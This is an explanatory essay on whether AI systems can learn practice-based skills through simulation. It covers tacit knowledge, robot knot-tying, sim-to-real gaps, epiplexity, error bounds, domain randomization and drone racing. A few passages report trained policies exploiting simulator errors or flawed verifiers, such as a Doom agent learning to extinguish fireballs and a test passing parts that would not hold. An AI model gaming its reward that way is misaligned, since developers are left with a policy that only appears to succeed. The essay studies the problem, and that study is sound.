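# Can AI Learn Experience-Dependent Skills in Simulation?

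## What practice teaches, and what it would mean to simulate it

An experience-dependent skill is one that people normally acquire through long practice with feedback, not from instructions alone. A trainee in surgery, laboratory work or negotiation can read the standard textbook in a few months but still needs years to become good. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also practise, and much of their practice happens inside computers. Developers let a system try a task in a program that imitates the physical world, train it on examples that another program produced, or have it play against copies of itself. It is an open question whether such practice can replace the years a person needs, and how much real experience a system would still need. The answer may differ from skill to skill.

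The early history of the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser shows what written instructions can leave out. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this new gas laser early in 1970, and other laboratories set out to build their own. By the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins had found seven in Britain that had built one or were trying, and he interviewed their members. He reported in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Yet a person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Collins also twice heard of attempts to learn from somebody who had all the particulars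 but had never built the device, and those attempts failed.

Part of the trouble was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. Earlier experience alone allowed a scientist at the Canadian laboratory to realize that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that builders then thought insignificant. Builders also thought some details mattered more than they did. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a group that took this advice found the job impossible. Another British group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

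Collins qualified this finding. Some scientists were competing and deliberately withheld information. He had also chosen a new, experimental field partly because it would show the effect clearly, and he allowed that a laboratory might one day succeed using only written sources. The study therefore shows that the written record was insufficient in this case, but not how much of the missing knowledge someone could have written down.

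### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a practitioner uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. Polanyi (1962) had argued earlier, in *Tacit Knowing*, that teaching does not remove the difficulty, because pupils must discover by their own effort what the teacher was unable to say. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a book, but the lists are useless to them until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

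"Has not" and "cannot" are very different obstacles, and Collins later took them apart. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unstated but statable. People keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that a newcomer needs to hear some detail. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily. The example in Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* is keeping one's balance on a bicycle.
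- Collective tacit knowledge is social: it belongs to a group, and individuals draw on it by living in the group. The rules of a language are like this, and so is the understanding that lets a cyclist get through traffic.

Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". Most real skills combine all three. For example, he says a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

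### What a learner gets from practice

*A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, describes five stages from novice to expert that help show what practice contributes. A novice driver follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a given speed. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to notice when one is straining. A competent driver chooses what to pay attention to, and feels responsible when the choice turns out badly. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a wet curve too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator automatically. According to Dreyfus, the proficient driver has not yet seen the outcomes of enough responses in enough situations to react without deliberating. A manual cannot replace this experience, because there are more situations than anyone could name.

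Practice provides a range of situations, the consequences of one's actions and feedback on success. For many skills, it also provides other people's reactions. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. To replace practice, it needs a counterpart for everything that practice provides.

To cover the range of situations, a simulation's designers have to generate varied starting points and conditions, including the ones a trained system will later get itself into. *Physical AI* (2026) treats this as a requirement for any training data, whatever their source. The requirement can be surprisingly hard to meet. For example, a program that handles a simulated rope at random mostly untangles it, so it rarely produces the complicated tangles a system could learn most from.

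The consequences of a simulated action depend on the simulator's physics. If the physics is wrong, a real robot can overshoot, or a part that slid smoothly in simulation can jam in reality. According to *Physical AI*, the usual check is to run the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and compare the responses.

Feedback needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an outcome is correct, and a verifier can be wrong even when the simulated physics is right. *Physical AI* gives the example of a test that counts a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not have held in a real fixture. A system trained against such a test gets better at passing it, but not necessarily at inserting parts so that they hold.

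Simulating other people's reactions is a different sort of problem, because a programmer has no equations of motion for predicting whether a negotiator's counterpart will bluff, take offence or walk out. A negotiation simulator has to include stand-ins for people, and the learner will not get from them any knowledge they collectively lack.

### The training methods, with a knot as the example

Knot-tying is a convenient example because researchers have taught it to robots in several ways. In most cases they want a policy, the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numbers that are adjusted during training. For a knot, the input might be the rope's position, and the output might be which segment to grasp, where to put it down and how high to lift it on the way.

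Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) trained policies this way in a physics simulator, without human demonstrations. It describes a knot by which parts of the rope cross over which others, and breaks the tying into steps that each change this pattern. The policy receives +1 if the rope reaches the intended pattern, 0 while the pattern stays the same, and −1 if it changes into anything else. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each move and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because leaving the pattern unchanged carries no penalty, the policy can nudge the rope into a better position before attempting the crossing, much as a person would. An earlier system, TWISTED, had to make each change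 in a single movement. With several movements available for each change, TWISTED-RL tied knots that TWISTED could not, including the overhand and the figure-eight.

That earlier system learned from synthetic data, which is generated by a program or model rather than recorded from the world. A program applied random actions to a simulated rope and kept the ones that changed the pattern of crossings in a valid way. A neural network then learned to predict, given a rope and a desired change, which action would produce that change.

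Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. *RoboHitch* (2026) uses it for hitches, knots that fasten a rope to an object. The policy learns from human demonstrations what to do given camera images and points marked along the rope. Copying can preserve a detail whose importance nobody understands, as it did with early TEA lasers. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's later remark that early builders gave their lasers a short top lead because the lasers they copied had one, without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. The paper doubts that this should be called knowledge, since nobody knew it, but imitation learning can still carry over a detail that neither the demonstrator nor the engineer has noticed, provided the recording captured it.

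In self-play, a system's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. Tying a knot involves no opponent, so somebody would first have to invent a contest, perhaps with one copy tying and another untying. Board games are already contests, which is one reason self-play did so well there first.

A policy that learns to tie a rope in simulation still has to work on a real one. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls this the performance gap and reserves "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. The distinction is useful because a robust policy may do well on a real robot even though its simulator was wrong in many respects.

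The gap can also be large for trivial reasons. When *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared several robot policies on matched tasks in simulation and on a real robot, every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One of them, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. This seems to have been mainly because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. The simulator was still a fair guide to which policies did better on the real robot, though it predicted their success rates poorly.

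### Three meanings of "compressing" experience

Claims that simulation compresses years of experience can mean that the learner takes less calendar time, needs fewer real trials, or faces less real-world risk. A method can provide one of these benefits without the others.

Chess is the clearest case of simulation saving time. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how a system can become unbeatable in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. It gets far more experience than any grandmaster, only faster, and this works because a game on a computer is as real as any other game of chess. Simulation does not guarantee this speed, however. For complicated tangles, the random procedure behind TWISTED collected 537 examples an hour on one processor core, or about one every seven seconds, which is not obviously quicker than a person with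 a rope. Saving time there would require running many processors at once.

In *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, Suresh and Atkeson (2026) taught a robot the flying knot with fewer real trials. In this trick, one hand flicks a hanging rope so that its end jumps through a loop. The robot started from a single human demonstration and practised on real ropes. After each attempt, it compared the rope's shape and speed at the moment the rope struck itself with those at the same moment in the demonstration. A crude model of the rope, a chain of 11 links, then converted the error into a correction for the next attempt. The model used the same settings for a metal chain as for rubber tubing, so it cannot have been accurate for both, but a correction in roughly the right direction is enough if the errors shrink from one attempt to the next. The robot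 succeeded within 10 trials on all seven ropes, and usually needed only two to five when it moved from one rope to another. The method used very little real experience and no mass simulation, but it did use human knowledge. Suresh and Atkeson took the idea of concentrating on the moment the rope strikes itself largely from instructional material for people, and the robot failed to learn the knot when it weighted errors equally over the whole motion.

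Lower risk is the oldest reason for using simulators. A pilot may spend as long rehearsing an engine failure on the ground as in the air, and repeat it as often, but nobody dies if the landing goes wrong. Lower risk may be the main reason to simulate surgery, even if doing so saves no time.

### Does a machine have to learn as people do?

Machines can learn some skills that experts cannot explain, depending on how the machines are built. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, so the programs lacked whatever the experts could not say. A neural network learns from examples or by trial and error, so it does not need anyone to explain the skill. Phones now routinely recognize faces, which was Polanyi's own example of something people know how to do but cannot explain.

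A skill may also be tacit partly because of how human bodies work. Polanyi showed that a cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Nobody can ride by following this formula, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might. Similarly, he says that expert typists slow down if they think about the keys, while a machine would not. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this concerns the process of typing rather than what the typist knows, and that a typist's knowledge is no less tacit because a machine can type. This seems right about knowledge, but whether a machine can acquire the skill is a question about the process, so Collins's observation still applies.

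In *Intelligence without Representation* (2002), Dreyfus argued instead that skill depends on bodily involvement in the world. He reasoned that any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways. To learn human skills, a learner must group situations as humans do, and trial and error cannot find that grouping unless something narrows the options. For people, he thought, three things narrow them: the built-in structure of the brain; the order in which a body meets the world, with things in reach coming early and often; and a shared sense of what counts as a satisfying result. A network with no up or down, no front or back and no emotional response to failure has none of these constraints, and Dreyfus called the odds against its learning to cope in the human world "overwhelming".

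Dreyfus's record as a forecaster is mixed. He wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess, though Collins defends him on the ground that he reasoned from what people then knew about chess programs. Chess is also a weak test of his argument, because its rules completely determine what can happen and who has won. Dreyfus thought neural networks were a good model of how past experience can shape action without stored rules, but he objected to networks without bodies. A simulated robot has a body of a kind, with arms and objects within reach, and is subject to simulated gravity. Its designers decide what counts as success. Applied to such a robot, his objection means that its body and measure of success must resemble ours wherever the task depends on them. The objection is stronger against a system that has only processed text.

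Collins disagrees even there, because he locates the difficulty in society. He holds that a person sufficiently immersed in a group's talk can pass for a member under questioning without having done the practical work, so language conveys a good deal of the practice. He thinks language models lack an upbringing, the early years in a family in which a child learns, among other things, to tell truth from lies, though he leaves open that later systems might acquire an equivalent. If Dreyfus is right, a system without a body should struggle most with surgery and bench work, whereas Collins's account predicts trouble wherever success depends on what other people will accept, as it does throughout a negotiation. Dreyfus himself admitted in a note that carrying on a conversation, which negotiation requires, does not seem to fit his picture of a body moving to relieve a felt tension, which he thought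 applied best to the basic skills of getting around.

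## How much a simulator can teach in principle

A simulator contains only what its builders put into it, yet systems have learned things in simulation that nobody knew beforehand. The game-playing program AlphaZero is the usual example. Its developers gave it no human games, only the rules of chess and a learning procedure, both easy to write down. After thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips, it played better than any person, and its neural network held megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the standard mathematical theories of information have trouble accounting for this, because they seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

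People can also learn something without receiving any new information. If a wide glass and a narrow one are equally tall, filled to the same level and tipped at the same rate, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong when asked, but they often get it right if they close their eyes, hold out their hands and imagine tipping the glasses. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) uses this puzzle to argue that running a model can teach us something even when we cannot see what the model's answer is based on.

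### Known rules and unknown rules

In Go, the rules determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. Most positions have far too many continuations for anyone to work out the answer, but more computation gets closer to it. The rules of a surgical simulation, by contrast, don't determine how a particular piece of real tissue tears. Someone has to enter how much force the tissue withstands, and if that number is wrong, a million simulated operations will train the policy on the wrong number. More computation won't correct it, because the simulation gets no new data from the real tissue.

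Tissue obeys known laws of physics, so in principle a simulator could reproduce its behaviour. Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that synthetic data could replace all natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce it. But simulating tissue this way would require measuring how the fibres are arranged in a particular patient, and it would take far more computation than anyone has. For most physical tasks, some of what a simulator needs is already known and the rest has to be measured. Engineers know the equations for a hanging rope fairly well but not the stiffness of a particular rope, so a few real measurements may be enough.

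A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the limit precise. Let W be some fact about the world, X everything the builders knew or recorded, and Y whatever the simulator produces from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A simulator built from ten recorded cuts can generate ten million simulated ones, but all of them together contain no more information about real tissue than the builders started with.

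The inequality also holds for Go, but it is not very informative there. The rules already determine the best move, so there is no uncertainty for information to reduce, and by this measure AlphaZero had nothing to learn.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo draw a related distinction for people who rehearse a movement mentally. Someone can imagine a swing to see what their current model of the movement predicts, but they also need to take a real swing to find out where that prediction is off and correct the model.

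### Information for a learner with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues attribute the AlphaZero puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain as much from a description of AlphaZero's training as from the finished player. Their alternative measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

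The definition starts from all the programs that assign probabilities to a dataset X and run within a time limit T. Among them, let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of further bits needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and time-bounded entropy is the value of the second term for P*, the part that still looks random. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that assigns every outcome the same probability. Researchers can estimate epiplexity roughly by training a neural network, plotting its prediction error during training, and measuring the area between that curve and its final level. The area is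 large if the network keeps improving for a long time.

One experiment by Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens (the units in which such models read data) for each rule. They compared three of the 256 possible rules. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, and there was little structure to absorb. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and absorbed a lot of structure. The three programs are almost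 the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, so we can't judge how much a simulator can teach from its size or the amount of data it produces.

Another experiment with rule 54 helps explain AlphaZero. A model with enough computing power, and a design that let it work through the intermediate rows, suddenly did better than one that predicted the last row directly. Its epiplexity dropped at the same point, probably because it had found the short rule and was applying it. Models with less computing power could not do this. Finzi and colleagues think these models instead learned about the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more space to write down than the rule does. A chess player cannot calculate to the end of the game either, and so has to learn about openings and pawn structures, which are not in the rules.

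Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, but not whether that structure is useful for a given task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether data with higher epiplexity is also more useful. They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average performance on seven tests. With so few data points, the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). They then used a running estimate of epiplexity to choose the training text for a larger model, which averaged 43.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best existing method. Epiplexity seems somewhat related to usefulness, but so far the practical gain is small and the evidence comes from text.

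### When self-play keeps producing something to learn

If computation can produce learnable structure, a system might keep teaching itself indefinitely. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this happens only under certain conditions. They consider language models that play three roles. A proposer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier checks the answers. Models trained this way often improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. In one earlier system, the proposer drifted towards trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input.

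Liu and colleagues' first condition is that setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and that the proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver. In programming, for example, running a program to get its output takes little computation, while working out the program from examples of its inputs and outputs is much harder. They measured much more learnable information in problems that asked for the program than in problems that asked for the output. The second condition is that the model's size or its thinking time must grow, or it will eventually be unable to absorb what the loop produces. The third condition is that the system must look for outside information suited to its current level, since a closed loop can only rework what is already in the model.

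They also measured epiplexity over repeated rounds of self-play on three kinds of coding problem. It fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became repetitive. This small experiment on an existing type of system supports their diagnosis of why loops fail, but it does not test their remedy, because they did not build a system that met all three conditions. They say their first condition can currently be met only where answers are easy to check, which would include chess and much programming but few negotiations.

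### How small errors add up

Suppose the rules are only approximately known and a task takes H steps. At each step, let p(s) be the real probability that the next state is s, and q(s) the simulated probability. The total variation distance between p and q, ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at that step. If this distance is at most e for every state and action, how far can a fixed policy's success rate in simulation be from its success rate in reality?

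Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work with the overlap between the two distributions. For every possible next state, take the smaller of p(s) and q(s). These numbers add up to at least 1 − e. We can therefore picture a real run and a simulated run side by side, starting in the same state, with their chance events matched so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. As long as they are in the same state, the policy acts the same way in both, and the argument applies again at the next step. The probability that they stay together for all H steps is at least (1 − e)^H, and if they do, either both succeed or both fail. So the success rates differ by at most

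1 − (1 − e)^H.

This is one form of the simulation lemma. With e = 0.001, the difference can be about 10 percentage points after 100 steps and 63 points after 1,000. A robot that chooses an action 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. To guarantee a difference of no more than 5 points over those 1,000 steps, e would have to be about 0.00005.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a total of rewards discounted by γ instead of a success rate. If each reward is between 0 and 1, this total is at most 1/(1 − γ), however long the task lasts. Lobel and Parr's bound on the error in this total, when the simulated rewards themselves are right, is

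γe / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe)].

The original lemma's bound had (1 − γ)² in the denominator. It is much looser for long tasks because it keeps counting new errors in runs that have already gone wrong. With γ = 0.999 and e = 0.001, the largest possible total is 1,000, so the original bound, which allows an error of 999, guarantees almost nothing. The new bound allows an error of 500.

These are worst-case bounds, and Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches theirs, which shows that it cannot be improved. In one world the system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1, while in the other it has probability e at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and from which it never returns. This case reaches the bound because every error is in the same direction and none can be undone.

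Each bound applies to a single fixed policy. If developers choose the policy that scores highest in the simulator, it can fall short of the best available policy in the real world by up to twice the bound, because the simulator's score may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. For the 100-step task, that gap could be up to 19 points.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The lemma assumes that the error is at most e in every state. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data instead, which can be a poor guide to how well a trained policy will do. Suppose 1,000 policies would each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 66%, even though that policy is no better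 than the rest.

Training makes this worse than picking from a fixed list does, because each update changes the policy to raise its simulated reward. If some state is unrealistically rewarding, the policy learns to go there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about a single crucial step, which a policy can learn to repeat.

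A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where the player has to survive monsters' fireballs. The policy learned to put the fireballs out, which is impossible in the real game (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Ha and Schmidhuber found that making the network's predictions more random helped, presumably because a trick that depends on a precise error then works less reliably. Domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics and appearance during training, uses a similar idea.

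*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in reality. It proves that even an accurate simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, excludes trivial cases in which every policy scores the same, and requires the set of policies to include some policy together with all small variations on it. The result also holds among policies within any chosen margin of the best.

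The theorem does not establish that the reversal is large, so the paper also calculates how many steps ahead a policy can plan before a reversal of a given size becomes possible. If e is 0.001 and we want to rule out simulation and reality each favouring a different policy by more than one step's full reward, the limit is about 33 steps. Making the simulator ten times as accurate raises the limit only to about 101 steps, because for small errors the limit grows with the square root of accuracy.

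Dann and colleagues tried to correct a simulator where its errors would do the most damage. They first trained neural networks in the usual way to simulate four simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, and then trained policies using only those networks. In three of the four tasks, the policies did badly in the original environment. With their new method, they searched for behaviour that exposed the simulator's largest errors and collected more data there. Using the same million steps of data, this method produced policies close to the best possible in all four tasks. The "real" environments were also physics simulators, so this was an easier test than a real machine would be. Average accuracy can mislead when judging a simulator. In a separate comparison of prediction errors for the pendulum, the new method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but lowered the error in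 the states that mattered most from 0.178 to 0.081.

### When errors do not matter

Some simulator errors don't affect any decision. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image badly, but the omission does no harm when training a robot whose task doesn't involve the television.

Other errors matter little because the policy can correct for them as it goes. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 cm from a target. In the simulator the arm moves exactly as far as commanded, but the real arm moves only 90% as far. If the robot gives one command and stops, it ends up 1 cm short. If it looks again and commands another movement, it ends up 1 mm short, and after a third movement, 0.1 mm. Because the real and simulated positions never coincide, the total variation is 1, its largest possible value, and the simulation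 lemma guarantees nothing. The policy still works, and would work for any real arm that moves in the commanded direction and less than twice as far as commanded. Suresh and Atkeson's crude rope model was good enough for a similar reason, although there the corrections came between attempts.

Simulator errors matter more when small differences between states grow over time than when they shrink. Suppose the simulator adds an error of size d at each step, and each step also multiplies existing errors by at most L. The total after H steps is then at most d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). If L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10d, but if L = 1.1, it could reach nearly 138,000d after 100 steps. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to learned simulators. Its bound on the error in a policy's total reward is tighter when the simulated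 dynamics, the reward and the policy all change gradually from one state to the next.

Frequent replanning may also help. The method in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short sequence of actions in a learned simulator, carries out the first, and then plans again from the state it actually reached. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the predicted and actual rewards differed little over 30 test runs. The paper suggests that the short plans and replanning were probably the reason, though it did not test that explanation separately.

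Feedback works only if the policy can detect an error in time and correct it. A surgical robot that drops a needle can pick it up again, but it cannot undo a tear in a blood vessel. A small error in the simulated strength of the vessel wall could therefore matter more than a large error in how the simulated needle sits in the gripper.

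## Physics simulators and transfer to real machines

Policies trained in simulators have beaten champion pilots at drone racing, in which small four-propeller aircraft fly through a series of gates. Human pilots steer by video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained Swift, a drone that races using only its onboard sensors and computer.

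They began by building the scene: the positions of seven gates, and equations for how the drone moves. The main equation is Newton's second law,

m dv/dt = F_propellers + F_air + mg,

where m is the drone's mass, v its velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. Each propeller's lift is proportional to the square of its speed, and that speed takes a moment to reach the commanded value. There is a similar equation for rotation. Altogether, 17 numbers describe the drone's state: its position, orientation, velocity, rate of rotation and four propeller speeds.

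The team then did system identification, which means using the real machine to measure the quantities in the equations. The air's force on a fast drone is hard to derive from theory, so they recorded real flights with motion-capture cameras, which track position precisely, and fitted the equations to the forces they found. They also modelled the battery, because its voltage affects how fast the propellers turn.

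The team trained the policy on 100 simulated drones at once. Simulators for other robots often run thousands of copies. The policy gained reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view, and lost reward for jerky commands and crashes. Training ran for 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

Before racing, a first policy flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in total. The recordings showed how the drone's accelerations differed from the simulated ones and how far its estimate of its position drifted. The team added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. This correction seems to have mattered a lot. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked the real data could not complete a lap.

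### Training on many simulators at once

Some quantities remain uncertain after measurement, and others change as parts wear. Domain randomization deals with this by giving each simulated run slightly different physics. Let ξ be the list of uncertain quantities, p the distribution that developers draw them from, and R(π, ξ) the average reward of policy π when the quantities have the values ξ. Training then maximizes

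J(π) = E_{ξ∼p}[R(π, ξ)],

which is the average over all these simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that developers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the randomized versions cover what the real machine might do.

Suppose a wheeled robot has to take a bend of radius r = 1 metre as fast as it can. It skids if v² is greater than μgr, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor. With g rounded to 10, the speed limit is √(10μ), or 2.45 metres per second on a real floor with μ = 0.6. The designers don't know μ, so they draw it uniformly from a range. The reward is the robot's speed, or zero if it skids. The policy cannot observe μ, so it has to use one speed for every floor.

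| Range of μ in training | Speed with the best average reward | Simulated floors on which it skids | Speed lost on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 2.35 m/s | none | 4% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.00 m/s | none | 18% |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.83 m/s | 1 in 6 | 25% |

Training on a wider range of floors makes the policy slow down for slippery ones it may never encounter. Optimizing average performance doesn't guarantee safety either. With the widest range, the best policy skids on the slipperiest sixth of floors, because going slowly enough for those would sacrifice too much speed on all the others.

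Real drones show a similar tradeoff. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained one policy for two sizes of racing drone and found that more randomization made flight more robust at first, but too much reduced speed. Wide ranges can still be useful. In *MonoRace* (2026), Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues varied most of their simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or more. On their fastest real lap, some measurements differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, and the drone still finished.

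### Reducing the need for caution

Giving a policy a memory can make it less cautious, because it can then infer hidden quantities from recent motion. The robot in the example could lock its wheels briefly on a straight stretch before the bend and infer μ from its deceleration, which is μg while it skids. If it then took the bend at the right speed for each floor, its average speed over the middle range of friction would rise from 2.00 to 2.44 metres per second. Developers often provide this memory with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The approach doesn't always work in practice, and *One Net to Rule Them All* reports that adapting to the drone during flight did not bring the hoped-for improvement.

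Another way is to measure more, so that the range can be narrower. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay by a venture investor, describes ASID, a University of Washington system in which a robot nudges an unfamiliar object, estimates the object's weight and friction from how it moves, and then plans in a simulator with those values. RialTo, an MIT system, reconstructs a whole room from a phone scan and trains the robot in the copy. The essay reports that RialTo's policies are about 67% more robust than those trained only on demonstrations.

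Researchers call this approach real-to-sim-to-real. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version. The company records a robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and builds a simulation from them. It checks the simulation by running the same actions in simulation and in the real world, then varies the objects, lighting and physics for training. World Labs says its policies use no real training data. That may be true, but the policies still depend on information from real recordings through the simulator.

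A third technique is to mix simulated practice with a few real examples. In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained policies in simulation, using simulated demonstrations and a million steps of practice. They then adjusted the policies with 15 or 30 real demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking cubes. The robot succeeded in 32 of 40 real attempts, compared with 15 of 40 for the next best method.

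Simulated data did not help every method in this experiment. A simple form of imitation learning succeeded 13 times with only the real demonstrations, but only 9 times when it first copied simulated ones. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that copying a small set of demonstrations covers too few situations, whereas practice also takes the robot into situations the demonstrations leave out. In a separate test of transfer between two simulators, cutting the number of new demonstrations from 100 to 10 reduced success at opening a drawer from 62% to 42%, so the first few demonstrations seem to help much more than later ones.

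### From random textures to racing champions

Domain randomization first became prominent as a way to train robot vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. In 2019, OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. That project introduced Automatic Domain Randomization. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes this method as making the simulated environments progressively harder. In the friction example, training might start with a single value of μ and widen the range as the policy improved.

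Learned walking also advanced in 2019. *Fifty Failures a Day* recounts how researchers in Zurich ran the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, for four minutes and recorded how the motors responded to commands. They trained a small neural network to imitate the motors' delays and friction and added it to their simulator. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot, which got up from a fall at the first attempt. By 2022 a four-legged robot trained entirely in simulation could hike an Alpine trail at close to human pace. In 2024 another learned to balance on a yoga ball, with the language model GPT-4 choosing the ranges for randomization.

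These demonstrations don't measure how often walking robots fall in daily use, but simulation is now an ordinary part of developing these robots. World Labs lists four-legged walking, along with aircraft and rockets, among the things engineers already develop and test in simulation.

The drone-racing system Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained it to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if the drone can still fly.

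In April 2025, MonoRace beat three world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, where the rules banned motion capture. It flew only one heat against each of them, and neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. Bahnam and colleagues also tested their policies' reliability. The safest completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), but it was much slower than the policy that raced in the final. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision.

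A human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the following season's contest in January 2026, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The institute's team had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, 2026). The machines' main weakness at that point seems to have been recovery rather than speed.

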